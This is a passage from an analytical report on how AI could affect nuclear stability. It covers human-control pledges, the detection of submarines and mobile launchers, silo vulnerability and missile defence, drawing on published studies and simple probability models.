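The best-known promise came from Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement that Renshaw and Hunnicutt quote in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The statement was not legally binding and did not define human control. China has since used vaguer language. Saalman notes that its November 2025 arms control paper calls for human control of "relevant weapons systems" without specifying nuclear ones.

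Other promises cover different parts of the process. Britain, France and the United States pledged in 2022 to keep people in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, which includes some of the work before and after the decision. Shanahan notes that this pledge did not mention AI, and that the final version of a later American declaration on military AI dropped similar wording about nuclear weapons. A law that Congress passed in 2024 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. Kimball also quotes American and Russian reports for the 2026 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States promises to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", while Russia says that human judgement plays a decisive role.

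Nuclear states have been less willing to accept rules from others. In September 2024, a military AI summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding declaration in favour of human control over nuclear weapons, but China did not sign it, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). India did not endorse it either.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations lists Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. China abstained, and no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). Britain, France and the United States voted against a demand close to their own stated policy. None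 of them has argued for letting a machine decide, so their votes suggest that they object to outside limits on their nuclear forces.

In September 2026, the United States and China also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a communication channel for serious incidents. But Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

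After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him describing a narrower agreement that covers only the launch of a "major military operation". The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither version, only Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control.

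### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

A system has a "human in the loop" if it cannot take a certain step until a person acts. Few experts oppose requiring this for nuclear launches. Scharre and Depp call China's acceptance of human control a valuable first step, and the requirement would rule out a modern version of the Soviet Dead Hand. Experts disagree about how much danger would remain. An article in War on the Rocks argues that preventing AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch.

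The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 explain why. People were in the loop, and if they had believed what their computers showed them, they could have helped to start a war while following the rule. A president who ordered a launch because of an inaccurate AI summary would also keep the promise that Biden and Xi made. Petrov was a useful check because he had reasons for doubt that did not come from the computer and was willing to report them. A person who sees only a finished assessment and has four minutes to approve a response has the same formal authority but is much less able to notice a mistake.

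The rule is also vague. Governments have not agreed on which steps need a person, or on how much that person must understand. Any agreement would be hard to verify, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show how a command centre uses its software. The Federation of American Scientists notes that states may have no way to confirm that a rival keeps its nuclear weapons under human control. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) responds to a different worry, that AI changes too quickly for agreements to be useful. It argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement made now could remain relevant for years.

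Several proposals would make the rule more specific. Kimball wants states to keep AI in early-warning systems physically disconnected from the systems that launch weapons, and not to use AI to choose nuclear targets. He also proposes "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would block any step towards nuclear use unless a person approved it. Shanahan would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and would have experts trace how errors in conventional systems might affect a nuclear decision.

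Disclosing that AI wrote a summary would help if the summary were misleading, because the president could ask to see the original reports. Physical separation would stop a faulty program from launching missiles by itself. Neither measure would have prevented the 1979 alarm, when false data reached people through a system they trusted.

Kimball's proposal to move away from prompt retaliation would protect against a wider range of errors, including those unrelated to AI. It would also put a government's silos at greater risk, which the government will accept more easily if it is confident that its submarines and mobile launchers would survive. The risk of an accident therefore depends partly on whether AI can find those submarines and launchers.

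## Can AI find and destroy hidden nuclear forces?

To find submarines and mobile launchers, an attacker has to pick a few faint signals out of an enormous amount of data. How much AI would help depends on what sensors can detect and how the side hiding them responds.

### What sensors can detect in the sea

Radar finds ships and aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them, but seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance. Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that navies therefore rely mostly on sound. Low-frequency sound can travel a long way under water, but differences in temperature and depth bend it, and noise from waves, animals and ships can mask it.

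Passive sonar detects the sound a submarine makes without revealing the listener, but it gives only the direction of the sound and perhaps a rough distance. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009. Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, so it works against a quiet submarine. But the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, which gives it time to leave.

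*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) is the most detailed public analysis of whether missile submarines can stay hidden. Stefanick cites Chinese naval estimates for the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide passage between Japanese islands. According to these estimates, a large listening array on the seabed could hear a slow submarine 5 to 63 kilometres away, depending on the conditions and the method, while an array towed behind a ship could hear it only 1 to 6 kilometres away. The seabed array could hear a fast submarine, which is much louder, up to 90 kilometres away.

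These ranges vary with conditions in the sea. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, and in the Barents Sea it has recently risen about tenfold per decade as shipping has increased. Stefanick notes that such differences can affect detection more than decades of work to make submarines quieter. Warming will change how sound travels underwater, according to *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), so today's detection ranges may not hold in the 2040s.

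Magnetic sensors can detect submarines without relying on sound, because a submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Ordinary instruments can detect this disturbance from about 1 kilometre away. It weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be eight times as sensitive to double its range. Some people claim that quantum sensors could reach 6 kilometres, which would require about 216 times the sensitivity. Even then, each sensor would cover only a little over 100 square kilometres of ocean.

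Satellite radar cannot penetrate far into seawater, but it might detect the faint pattern that a submarine's wake leaves on the surface. Radar works at night and through cloud. American and Soviet scientists began studying this method in the 1970s. In simulations by Chinese researchers, the chance of detection fell sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, or when the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep, and Stefanick found no public evidence that radar can track them reliably.

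Lasers can penetrate the upper layers of the sea but not clouds, which cover between half and four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait. A satellite in low orbit travels about 7 kilometres a second, so it would have to fire about 2,000 laser pulses a second to hit a submarine hull 10 metres wide three times as it passed overhead. Any other object of that size would look much the same.

### How AI could combine weak signals

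None of these sensors is good enough alone, but AI could combine signals that are each too weak to act on. A simple rule shows why this could be powerful:

odds after = odds before × strength of signal 1 × strength of signal 2 × …

The strength of a signal is how many times more likely it is to appear over a submarine than over empty sea. Suppose one submarine is somewhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, which a navy divides into 100,000 equal squares. The odds against its being in any given square are about 100,000 to 1. A single signal with a strength of 100 leaves the odds at 1,000 to 1 against, so analysts who looked at each sensor separately would ignore it. But if sonar, a magnetic sensor and a radar satellite all pick up signals of that strength in the same square, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour.

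Combining three sensors to find submarines works only if their signals are independent. A decoy that copies both a submarine's noise and its magnetic signature will fool two sensors at once. The searching navy also needs all three sensors to cover the same place at about the same time, across the whole ocean.

Tracking a submarine is a separate problem from detecting it. Tracking software joins a series of detections into a path, but false alarms also form plausible paths. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, the software can lose a target even with unlimited computing power. Better AI cannot recover information that the sensors never collected. AI would also need recordings to learn from, which each country can collect more easily in its own waters than in an enemy's.

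Sanchez reaches a similar conclusion in a more recent study, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), which examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. The only real improvement Sanchez found was an incremental one, the use of AI to process passive sonar signals. Sanchez considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades.

Others expect submarines to become much easier to find. ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) describes an Australian study that looked 30 years ahead and found that missile submarines' current advantages are "likely to evaporate". According to Asia Times, David Stupples argues in an article that AI could merge data from many sources, predict where submarines will go and make the oceans transparent. *Fluid Foundations* points out that much of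 the progress in ocean sensing has civilian causes, such as climate research. Sensors could therefore spread through the oceans even if no navy set out to build a surveillance network.

Stefanick and Sanchez are more convincing about the next decade or two, because they identify a physical or practical limit for each known sensor. Their forecasts are less reliable if AI speeds up ocean science. If research sped up tenfold, as Pruet and colleagues imagined, the 20 years of progress that Stefanick allows for would take two years.

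### How long a search would take

Stefanick also calculated how long a navy would need to find a fleet already at sea. In this scenario, ten American attack submarines hunt five Russian or Chinese missile submarines that patrol 3 million square kilometres near their own coasts. Each hunter moves at 10 kilometres an hour and always detects a submarine within 10 kilometres. The Americans know which fifth of the area each target is in, so two hunters search each fifth. There are no false alarms, and nobody interferes with the search.

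Even with these generous assumptions, it would take 63 days to sweep the area once. A moving submarine can wander into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it grows ever more slowly:

chance of finding a submarine = 1 − e^(−days of searching ÷ 63)

The Americans would need about 180 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding any given submarine, and their chance of finding all five by then would be 77 per cent. After 60 days, their chance of having found all five would be about 10 per cent. By the same formula, they would need about eight months for a 90 per cent chance of finding all five.

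AI could shorten the search by increasing the range at which the hunters detect a submarine. Doubling the range would halve the search time. To find all five submarines within a day with 90 per cent confidence, AI would have to increase the range about 240-fold, from 10 kilometres to 2,400. American submarines would be even harder to find, because they patrol an area at least ten times as large.

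A navy could instead try to follow every submarine with underwater drones. Batteries run down, so each drone would have to hand over to another, and nobody would know in advance where. If drones could signal to each other over 10 kilometres, Stefanick calculates, about 100,000 would have to wait across 10 million square kilometres of ocean, with more travelling or under repair. The number depends mainly on how far the drones can communicate, and 1,000 would be enough if they could signal over 100 kilometres without giving themselves away. Pimpale expects AI to make drones cheaper, which would make such a fleet more affordable, but the submarine might still hear their signals.

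### How the US Navy followed Soviet submarines

A navy can avoid having to search for submarines by following each one from the moment it leaves port. The United States did this during the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, later said of Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy summarised a finding by the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green that, from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realise. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and many had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was also slow to change its tactics and quieten its submarines. Even so, in Winter-Levy's account,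 the United States was never close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

This history weakens the claim that hidden forces are always safe. A superpower that cared greatly about its deterrent left much of its fleet exposed for years. A future leader in AI might gain a similar advantage before its rival noticed.

That advantage would be difficult to repeat in the same way. In 1985 the United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific, compared with 50 in the whole navy in 2022. Stefanick thinks the newest Russian missile submarines may be almost as quiet as American ones, and a hunter that is no quieter or faster than its target cannot follow it secretly for long. China has not mastered quieting technology as fully, but a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the navy could not be highly confident of finding Chinese missile submarines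 once a crisis began. China is also getting better at hunting submarines, though according to the Hoover Institution's *Submarines*, American submarines are still quite good at evading its hunters.

### Why mobile launchers are hard to catch

Missile trucks are easier to see than submarines, because radar and cameras work on land, but they can move before an attack arrives. Suppose a satellite sees a launcher and then loses it. The launcher could be anywhere within a circle that grows as it drives:

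area to search = π × (speed × time since last sighting)²

Doubling either the time or the speed therefore quadruples the area. For illustration, the table assumes that a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and that each warhead can destroy a launcher within 3 kilometres.

| Time since last sighting | Area the launcher could be in | Warheads needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | at least 5 |
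| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | at least 45 |
| 1 hour | 5,030 km² | at least 178 |
| 3 hours | 45,200 km² | at least 1,600 |

Three hours after a mobile launcher was last located, an attacker would need almost every warhead the United States has deployed to be sure of hitting that one launcher. In practice the area it could be in is smaller, because launchers need suitable roads and spend much of their time parked. But a launcher can also move during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile. If it set off when the missile did, it could escape most of the warheads, even if a satellite had been watching it until then. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than ten minutes, so the attacker gains more from firing at close range than from a slightly faster computer.

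Computers can still save time by recognising launchers in images. In 2016, American intelligence agencies had a $10 million project to train software for this, according to Defense One's *The Increasingly Automated Hunt for Mobile Missile Launchers* (2016). The software was meant only to recognise launcher-shaped objects well enough to alert an analyst. Targeting requires far fewer mistakes. Suppose 100 launchers are moving among 100,000 ordinary lorries. If the software mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher, it will produce 100 false targets, and the attacker will need twice as many weapons. If AI reduced the error rate to one in 10,000, there would be only ten false targets.

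A launcher also rarely travels alone. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) notes that it needs guards with their own vehicles. In most countries a separate crew handles the warhead, which usually travels apart from the missile. These groups have to communicate, and an enemy can listen to their radios or follow their vehicles using drones, hacked security cameras and mobile phones. AI could combine these clues to find the launcher. Putting the warhead on the missile before leaving the base would make the launcher easier to hide from this search but increase the risk of a nuclear accident.

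### What it would cost to track them from space

Radar satellites could in principle track mobile missile launchers through cloud and at night. MacDonald modelled such a system in *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and found that an attacker would need 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions. The whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars. The thesis also identifies several countermeasures that are cheap or that states already have, and concludes that radar satellites are unlikely to make mobile missiles significantly more vulnerable.

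If AI cut the cost tenfold, the United States could easily afford such a system, so the countermeasures matter more to MacDonald's argument than the price.

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin of Tsinghua University doubted that an American radar system then under consideration could continuously track China's DF-31 mobile missile. But Li still could not guarantee that the launchers would survive, because the United States had so many warheads. An attacker with enough weapons can bombard every area where a launcher might be, so better tracking is most useful to an attacker with a limited arsenal.

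Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, think a combination of new technologies could allow an attacker to track launchers, submarines and bombers continuously. They also think the same technologies could help states deceive attackers, detect an attack and communicate during one.

The peacetime surprise attack that Pimpale describes would require none of this tracking, because the launchers would still be at their bases. Dispersal protects them only if the government sees an attack coming or keeps some launchers on patrol all the time, at greater cost and risk.

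### Silos and accuracy

An attacker does not have to find silos, only to hit them accurately. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whose work Pimpale draws on, argued in 2017 that better accuracy was making hardened targets vulnerable just as better sensors were exposing hidden ones. A standard approximation shows why accuracy matters so much:

chance of destroying a silo = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ typical miss)²)

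The lethal radius is how close a warhead has to land to destroy its target, and the typical miss distance is the distance within which half of all warheads land. If both are 200 metres, one warhead has a 50 per cent chance of success. Halving the typical miss distance to 100 metres raises the chance to 94 per cent. Achieving the same chance without improving accuracy would take a warhead eight times as powerful, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of explosive power.

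With two independent warheads per silo, the same improvement would raise the chance of destroying it from 75 to 99.6 per cent. In an attack on 300 silos, about 75 would survive at the old accuracy and one or two at the new. These figures assume that every missile works and that the first explosion does not destroy or deflect the second warhead.

Missiles became accurate enough to threaten silos without modern AI. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. AI could improve guidance further, but silos are already the most vulnerable part of a large arsenal. Their owner relies on launch on warning, or on an attacker being unable to find its other nuclear forces.

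### Countermeasures

The hiding side does not need AI as good as the searcher's, because many countermeasures are simple.

| Countermeasure | What it does | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Netting, covered roads and tunnels | Hides launchers between sightings | Netting is cheap; tunnels cost more and take longer |
| Decoy launchers | Forces the attacker to follow and hit more vehicles | Cheap if they only have to look right, more expensive if they must move and send radio signals |
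| Faster driving | Quadruples the search area if speed doubles | Needs good roads and practised crews |
| Jamming radar satellites | Hides real objects or creates false ones | Realistic false images require precise knowledge of the satellite's position |
| Attacking satellites | Opens gaps in coverage, during which launchers can move | Very provocative, and could start the war it is meant to prevent |
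| Submarine decoys | Attract hunters to the wrong place | A recording and an underwater loudspeaker may be enough; drone decoys cost more |
| Protected home waters | Exposes hunters to sensors, aircraft and mines | Ties down warships that have other work |

Russia and China both keep missile submarines in protected home waters, which strategists call "bastions". Hunters entering a bastion risk being found first, and Stefanick describes the result as two competing searches:

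chance that defenders find the hunter first = defenders' rate ÷ (defenders' rate + hunter's rate)

If the defenders have four times the hunter's chance of success on any given day, they will find the hunter first 80 per cent of the time. They can improve these odds by adding sensors and can use loud active sonar because they do not have to hide. In 2017 China announced plans to spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. That is roughly a thousandth of what MacDonald's radar satellites would cost, though the two systems have different purposes.

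If the crew of a missile submarine suspects that something is following it, they can also sail through a field of friendly sensors to expose the pursuer. For these reasons, Stefanick expects new underwater technology to protect missile submarines more quickly than it threatens them. Bastions are less useful to a country whose submarines have to hide in the open ocean, and a small navy has fewer ships to defend one.

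### Geist's case that AI helps the deceiver

Edward Geist expects AI to make military deception more effective, and he and Marjory Blumenthal have suggested that deception could be AI's "killer app". Machine learning can produce convincing images, sounds and radio messages, so a state could use it to fill an enemy's sensors with false targets. A state can also exploit flaws in the enemy's software. In one experiment, researchers put printed patterns on car roofs, which hid the cars from software that searches aerial photographs.

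Experts brought together by RAND in 2017 disagreed about whether AI could find and target an enemy's retaliatory forces, according to *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018). One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. Another group disagreed because it thought most machine-learning methods were inherently open to manipulation, and that states would use this weakness to hide their launchers. This group included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes fakes and another tries to spot them, so both improve. At a later workshop, policy officials suggested attacking the sensors and communications instead of the AI.

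Deception has an advantage because it only has to create doubt. If a searcher finds 200 apparent launchers and knows that half are fake, it has to destroy all 200 or accept that some real ones may survive. But a good fake has to fool every sensor that observes it. A plastic truck may fool a camera but look too cold to an infrared sensor, and it will lack the radio traffic of a real launcher's guards. A deceiver also has to guess which software the searcher uses, and it may not learn that it guessed wrong until an attack begins.

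Stefanick expects AI to improve underwater deception only gradually, because playing a recording of a submarine already works fairly well. Geist's argument is therefore more persuasive on land, where launchers face several kinds of sensor and simple decoys are easier to expose.

### The chance of finding everything

Suppose a rival has 110 hidden targets, of which 100 are launchers and ten are submarines, and an attacker has to destroy them all. If the odds are independent:

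chance of destroying all = (chance of destroying each)^110

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 110 | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one submarine survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.35% | 5.5 | 40% |
| 99% | 33% | 1.1 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 | 1% |

The last column matters because a single submarine can carry a large part of an arsenal. Winter-Levy puts the maximum at about 200 warheads.

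The chance of destroying every hidden target depends as much on the number of targets as on the success rate against each. In a surprise attack in peacetime, there might be only four submarines to find. A 95 per cent chance against each would then give an 81 per cent chance of destroying all four. Against Britain's single patrolling submarine, the chance would be 95 per cent. The need to destroy every target therefore protects large, dispersed arsenals much better than small ones.

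Shared failures also change the chance of destroying every target. If each of 110 targets has a 95 per cent chance of destruction, an average of 5.5 will survive whether or not the failures are linked. But linked failures happen together, so there are more occasions when nothing fails. Suppose the only possible failure is a software fault that has a 10 per cent chance of occurring and would spare half the targets. Each target still has a 95 per cent chance of destruction, but the chance of destroying all 110 is 90 per cent, compared with 0.35 per cent if the failures were independent, and there is a 10 per cent chance that 55 survive.

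A calculation that assumes independence can therefore make a disarming strike look less likely to succeed than it is. It can also hide how bad a failure would be. A leader might prefer a near certainty of losing a few cities to a one in ten chance of losing 50, or the reverse.

### Why nobody can rehearse the attack

To judge a risk of that kind, a leader would need to know how likely a shared fault is. Engineers usually find this out by testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a fault occurs in fewer than 1 per cent of attacks, they would need about 300 test attacks in realistic conditions without a failure. They cannot run these tests, because a full rehearsal against the real targets would be an attack.

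Some parts are easier to test. A navy can follow a rival's submarines for years without firing at them, and check its estimates when they return to port. Jeremiah's confidence came from this kind of practice. Satellites can photograph submarines in port, so the navy may know how many are at sea. An air force can practise tracking a rival's launchers during exercises, but counting them is harder because the rival could keep extra launchers in tunnels.

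An attacker cannot learn from peacetime practice how its rival would behave in a war. The rival might have decoys or jammers it had never switched on, and might send every submarine to sea at once. The attacker would also have to hit all the targets within minutes, which no navy or air force has ever done. The argument is therefore a weak reason to think the weapons cannot be found, but a much stronger reason to doubt that an attacker could know in advance whether it had found enough of them.

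### Is partial success enough?

Even a very good strike would probably miss something, so the practical question is how much that matters. According to a sample grant proposal from the Stanton Foundation (2021), experts fall into two broad camps. One believes that improving technology favours the attacker, and the other thinks sensible investment can protect even small arsenals. This is partly why they also disagree about whether the United States should try to limit the damage its enemies could do.

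The mutual-destruction school considers trying to destroy a rival's hidden nuclear forces pointless and dangerous. If a few surviving warheads can destroy several cities, the attacker loses more than it could gain. Rivals can also respond by building more weapons. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each hidden target, increasing the number of targets from 110 to 220 reduces its chance of destroying them all from 33 to 11 per cent.

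The damage-limitation school replies that governments have never been content to rely on mutual destruction. Geist and Lohn describe it as a condition that both superpowers hoped to escape. In 1986 the United States publicly stated that its attack submarines would threaten Soviet missile submarines from the start of a war, even though nobody could be sure of sinking them all. One reason for wanting to limit damage is that the United States also promises to defend its allies. Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, thought that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that Europeans needed 95 per cent to feel safe. Lower expected American losses would make the promise more believable.

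Pimpale takes this second view, arguing that some leaders might accept losing "a city or two", particularly if they were already at war. The actual loss would depend on which weapons survived, since a submarine could do far more damage than a launcher.

Damage limitation is most tempting when a leader thinks war is coming anyway. Suppose a full attack by the rival would cause 100 units of damage, and striking first would reduce this to 5. If the leader thinks the chance of being attacked is above 5 per cent, striking first leads to less expected damage. If a first strike would only halve the damage, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent. The calculation leaves out the people the first strike would kill and any chance of settling the crisis, but it shows how better tracking could make a crisis more dangerous long before a disarming strike became reliable.

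The historical record partly supports each school. The United States spent heavily on accurate missiles and submarine hunting, which makes little sense if officials thought only a perfect strike was worth planning for. But it never launched a first strike, even when it could track much of the Soviet submarine fleet. The prospect of partial success has been enough to attract money and influence war plans, but it has never persuaded a leader to attack a nuclear-armed rival.

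## Can an attacker stop the retaliation?

Even a very successful first strike would probably leave its victim with some weapons. The attacker could then try to shoot down the victim's missiles or stop the launch order from reaching the crews. The difficulties of missile defence are fairly well known, because the United States has spent about $400 billion on it since 1957. Attacks on nuclear command are much harder to judge, because governments keep the details of their networks secret.

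### Hitting a missile while its engines burn

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a public study led by Frederick Lamb, Laura Grego and James Wells, examines whether the United States could, within the next 15 years, stop one intercontinental missile from North Korea or ten fired in quick succession. It does not cover Russia or China, whose larger and more sophisticated forces would be harder to stop.

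An intercontinental missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. During this boost phase the missile is bright, easy to track and still carrying all its warheads, so one hit can stop them all. But interceptors have little time to reach it. Sensors need about 45 seconds to detect a liquid-fuelled missile such as North Korea's Hwasong-15 with confidence, and another 20 to estimate its path. That would leave an interceptor about 195 seconds to reach the missile in time to protect the whole United States. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns faster and would leave only about 100 seconds.

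An interceptor with a top speed of 5 kilometres a second covers less than 500 kilometres in 100 seconds, and it would be chasing the missile from behind as the missile flew inland over China. The physicists found no safe position at sea or in the air from which such an interceptor could protect Boston against a Hwasong-18 launched from north-central North Korea. Russia and China can put their launchers much further from the coast than North Korea can.

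Interceptors in orbit can pass over any country, but only briefly. The physicists estimate that an interceptor released from orbit could reach a Hwasong-15 up to about 1,000 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers only about 0.6 per cent of the Earth's surface, so nearly all the interceptors are out of range at any moment. The United States would need at least 400 to always have one within range.

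The Hwasong-18 burns faster, so an interceptor has roughly half as long to reach it. The interceptor can therefore travel about half as far and cover a quarter of the area, so the United States would need four times as many interceptors. If ten missiles took off together, it would need ten times that number.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | Interceptors needed if officers have 30 seconds to decide |
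|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These are minimum figures because they assume that every interceptor works, North Korea uses no countermeasures, and the system does not protect Alaska or the northernmost American cities. They are well below the 100,000 interceptors that Pimpale allows for stopping ten missiles.

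AI could help most by saving time. Against ten Hwasong-18s, giving officers 30 seconds to decide raises the number of interceptors required by 20,000. If software could reliably distinguish an attack from a satellite launch within a second or two, the United States could do without most of those extra interceptors. But a mistake would send interceptors towards a harmless rocket, possibly over Chinese or Russian territory. Machine learning might also estimate a missile's path sooner, though the physicists say that nobody has measured how much sooner. An interceptor travelling at 4 kilometres a second gains only 4 kilometres of reach for each second saved.

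The enemy can respond by launching more missiles at once from the same area. The physicists estimate that each extra missile would cost about $20 million and force the defender to spend roughly 1,000 times as much. Their figures for the interceptors date from 2012, and they accept that cheaper rockets and mass production could reduce the cost by a factor of ten or more. After a tenfold reduction, the defender would still spend about 100 times more than the enemy. The enemy could also launch decoy rockets, program its missiles to swerve, or destroy some of the satellites to open a gap in the defense.

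### Telling warheads from decoys

Once the engines stop, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This midcourse phase gives the defender more time but makes the target harder to identify. With no air to slow light objects down, a balloon made of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The launching country can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them. It can also vary their shapes, temperatures and movements so that no two look alike, and break up the rocket's last stage to add debris.

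The atmosphere strips away the light decoys only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes. An interceptor that waits until then can protect a city or a military base, but not a whole country.

The main American defence against long-range missiles, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each interceptor releases a "kill vehicle" that steers itself into the target. The vehicle's infrared sensor detects the approaching objects about a minute before impact, but only as points of light, and it cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

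The system had hit its target in 11 of 20 US tests since 1999, according to the American Physical Society. Intercepting a missile in war would be harder. The organisers timed every successful test so that the sun would light up the target against a dark sky. When they used decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to expect the difference. The Pentagon's testing office still says the system can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures.

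Suppose each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success, in line with the test record, and failures are independent. Firing three at each object would raise the chance of hitting it to about 91 per cent. The 44 existing interceptors would then be enough for 14 objects. If an enemy launched 25 warheads, each with nine convincing decoys, the defender would face 250 objects and need 750 interceptors. Software that identified every decoy would reduce the number of interceptors needed to 75.

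AI could improve midcourse defence most by helping to tell warheads from decoys, if it had reliable data on the enemy's decoys. A defender with cheap enough interceptors could also try to hit everything. Pimpale forecasts a cost of $3 million per ground-based interceptor, so 750 would cost $2.25 billion. But the enemy could respond with more decoy balloons, which are far cheaper than interceptors.

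Some countermeasures would defeat the sensors. A large nuclear explosion in space can create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres across. Some missile-tracking radars could not detect missiles through it, and the others would be worse at distinguishing warheads from decoys.

### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to design a much larger shield, which his administration soon named Golden Dome. The order called for "proliferated space-based interceptors" that could hit missiles during the boost phase. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* calls Golden Dome the boldest missile defence project since the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983 to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete".

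In May 2025, Trump said Golden Dome would cost about $175 billion and take about three years to build. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes the three-year estimate as generous. The $3.5 trillion estimate that Winter-Levy gave 80,000 Hours is 20 times Trump's figure, but it covers 20 years and may assume a different design, so the two are not directly comparable.

The older ground-based system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests, but this record is little evidence of how well interceptors in orbit would work. An orbital interceptor would have to find the dim body of an accelerating missile beside its very bright exhaust, and as of February 2025 nobody had demonstrated a way to do this.

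Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, argue that space-based interceptors would be an "expensive yet brittle" defence. They think Russia and China could easily find effective countermeasures, and that the project would encourage both to respond dangerously.

Supporters of missile defence sometimes cite Israel's success against rockets and missiles. *Golden Dome*, an assessment by the Union of Concerned Scientists, where Grego works, argues that this is not evidence that an American shield would work. Israel's Iron Dome was built to stop simple rockets flying at about 1 kilometre a second, whereas an intercontinental warhead travels at more than 7.

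Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 is a closer comparison. Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles, and roughly half failed on their own. Israel and its allies, who had advance warning, shot down an estimated 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. That was a success against conventional missiles, but if the 12 to 24 that got through had carried nuclear warheads, Israel could have lost most of its cities.

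### What an imperfect shield would let through

Suppose that 25 warheads survive a first strike, the victim launches them all, and the shield has an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each one:

average number that arrive = 25 × (1 − 0.9) = 2.5

chance that none arrives = 0.9^25 = about 7%

There is therefore a 93 per cent chance that at least one warhead gets through. The next table shows how good the shield would have to be to change this.

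| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 2.5 | 7% |
| 95% | 1.25 | 28% |
| 99% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 99.6% | 0.1 | 90% |

Against 25 warheads, a missile defence would need a 99.6 per cent chance of stopping each one to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all. The American Physical Society cites an estimate that a single warhead could kill a million people in a large city. At that rate, a defence that stops 90 per cent of the warheads would still allow 2.5 million deaths on average, but it might prevent more than 20 million. People who want to limit the damage of a nuclear war can therefore support a defence that would not make a first strike safe.

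Interceptor failures might not be independent. If the defender's software mistook decoys for warheads, firing more interceptors would not help, and every warhead might get through. A shield with a one in ten chance of failing completely would also let through an average of 2.5 warheads, but in any one attack either all 25 would get through or none would. Without realistic tests, a leader could not know which kind of shield the country had.

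### Delivery without long-range missiles

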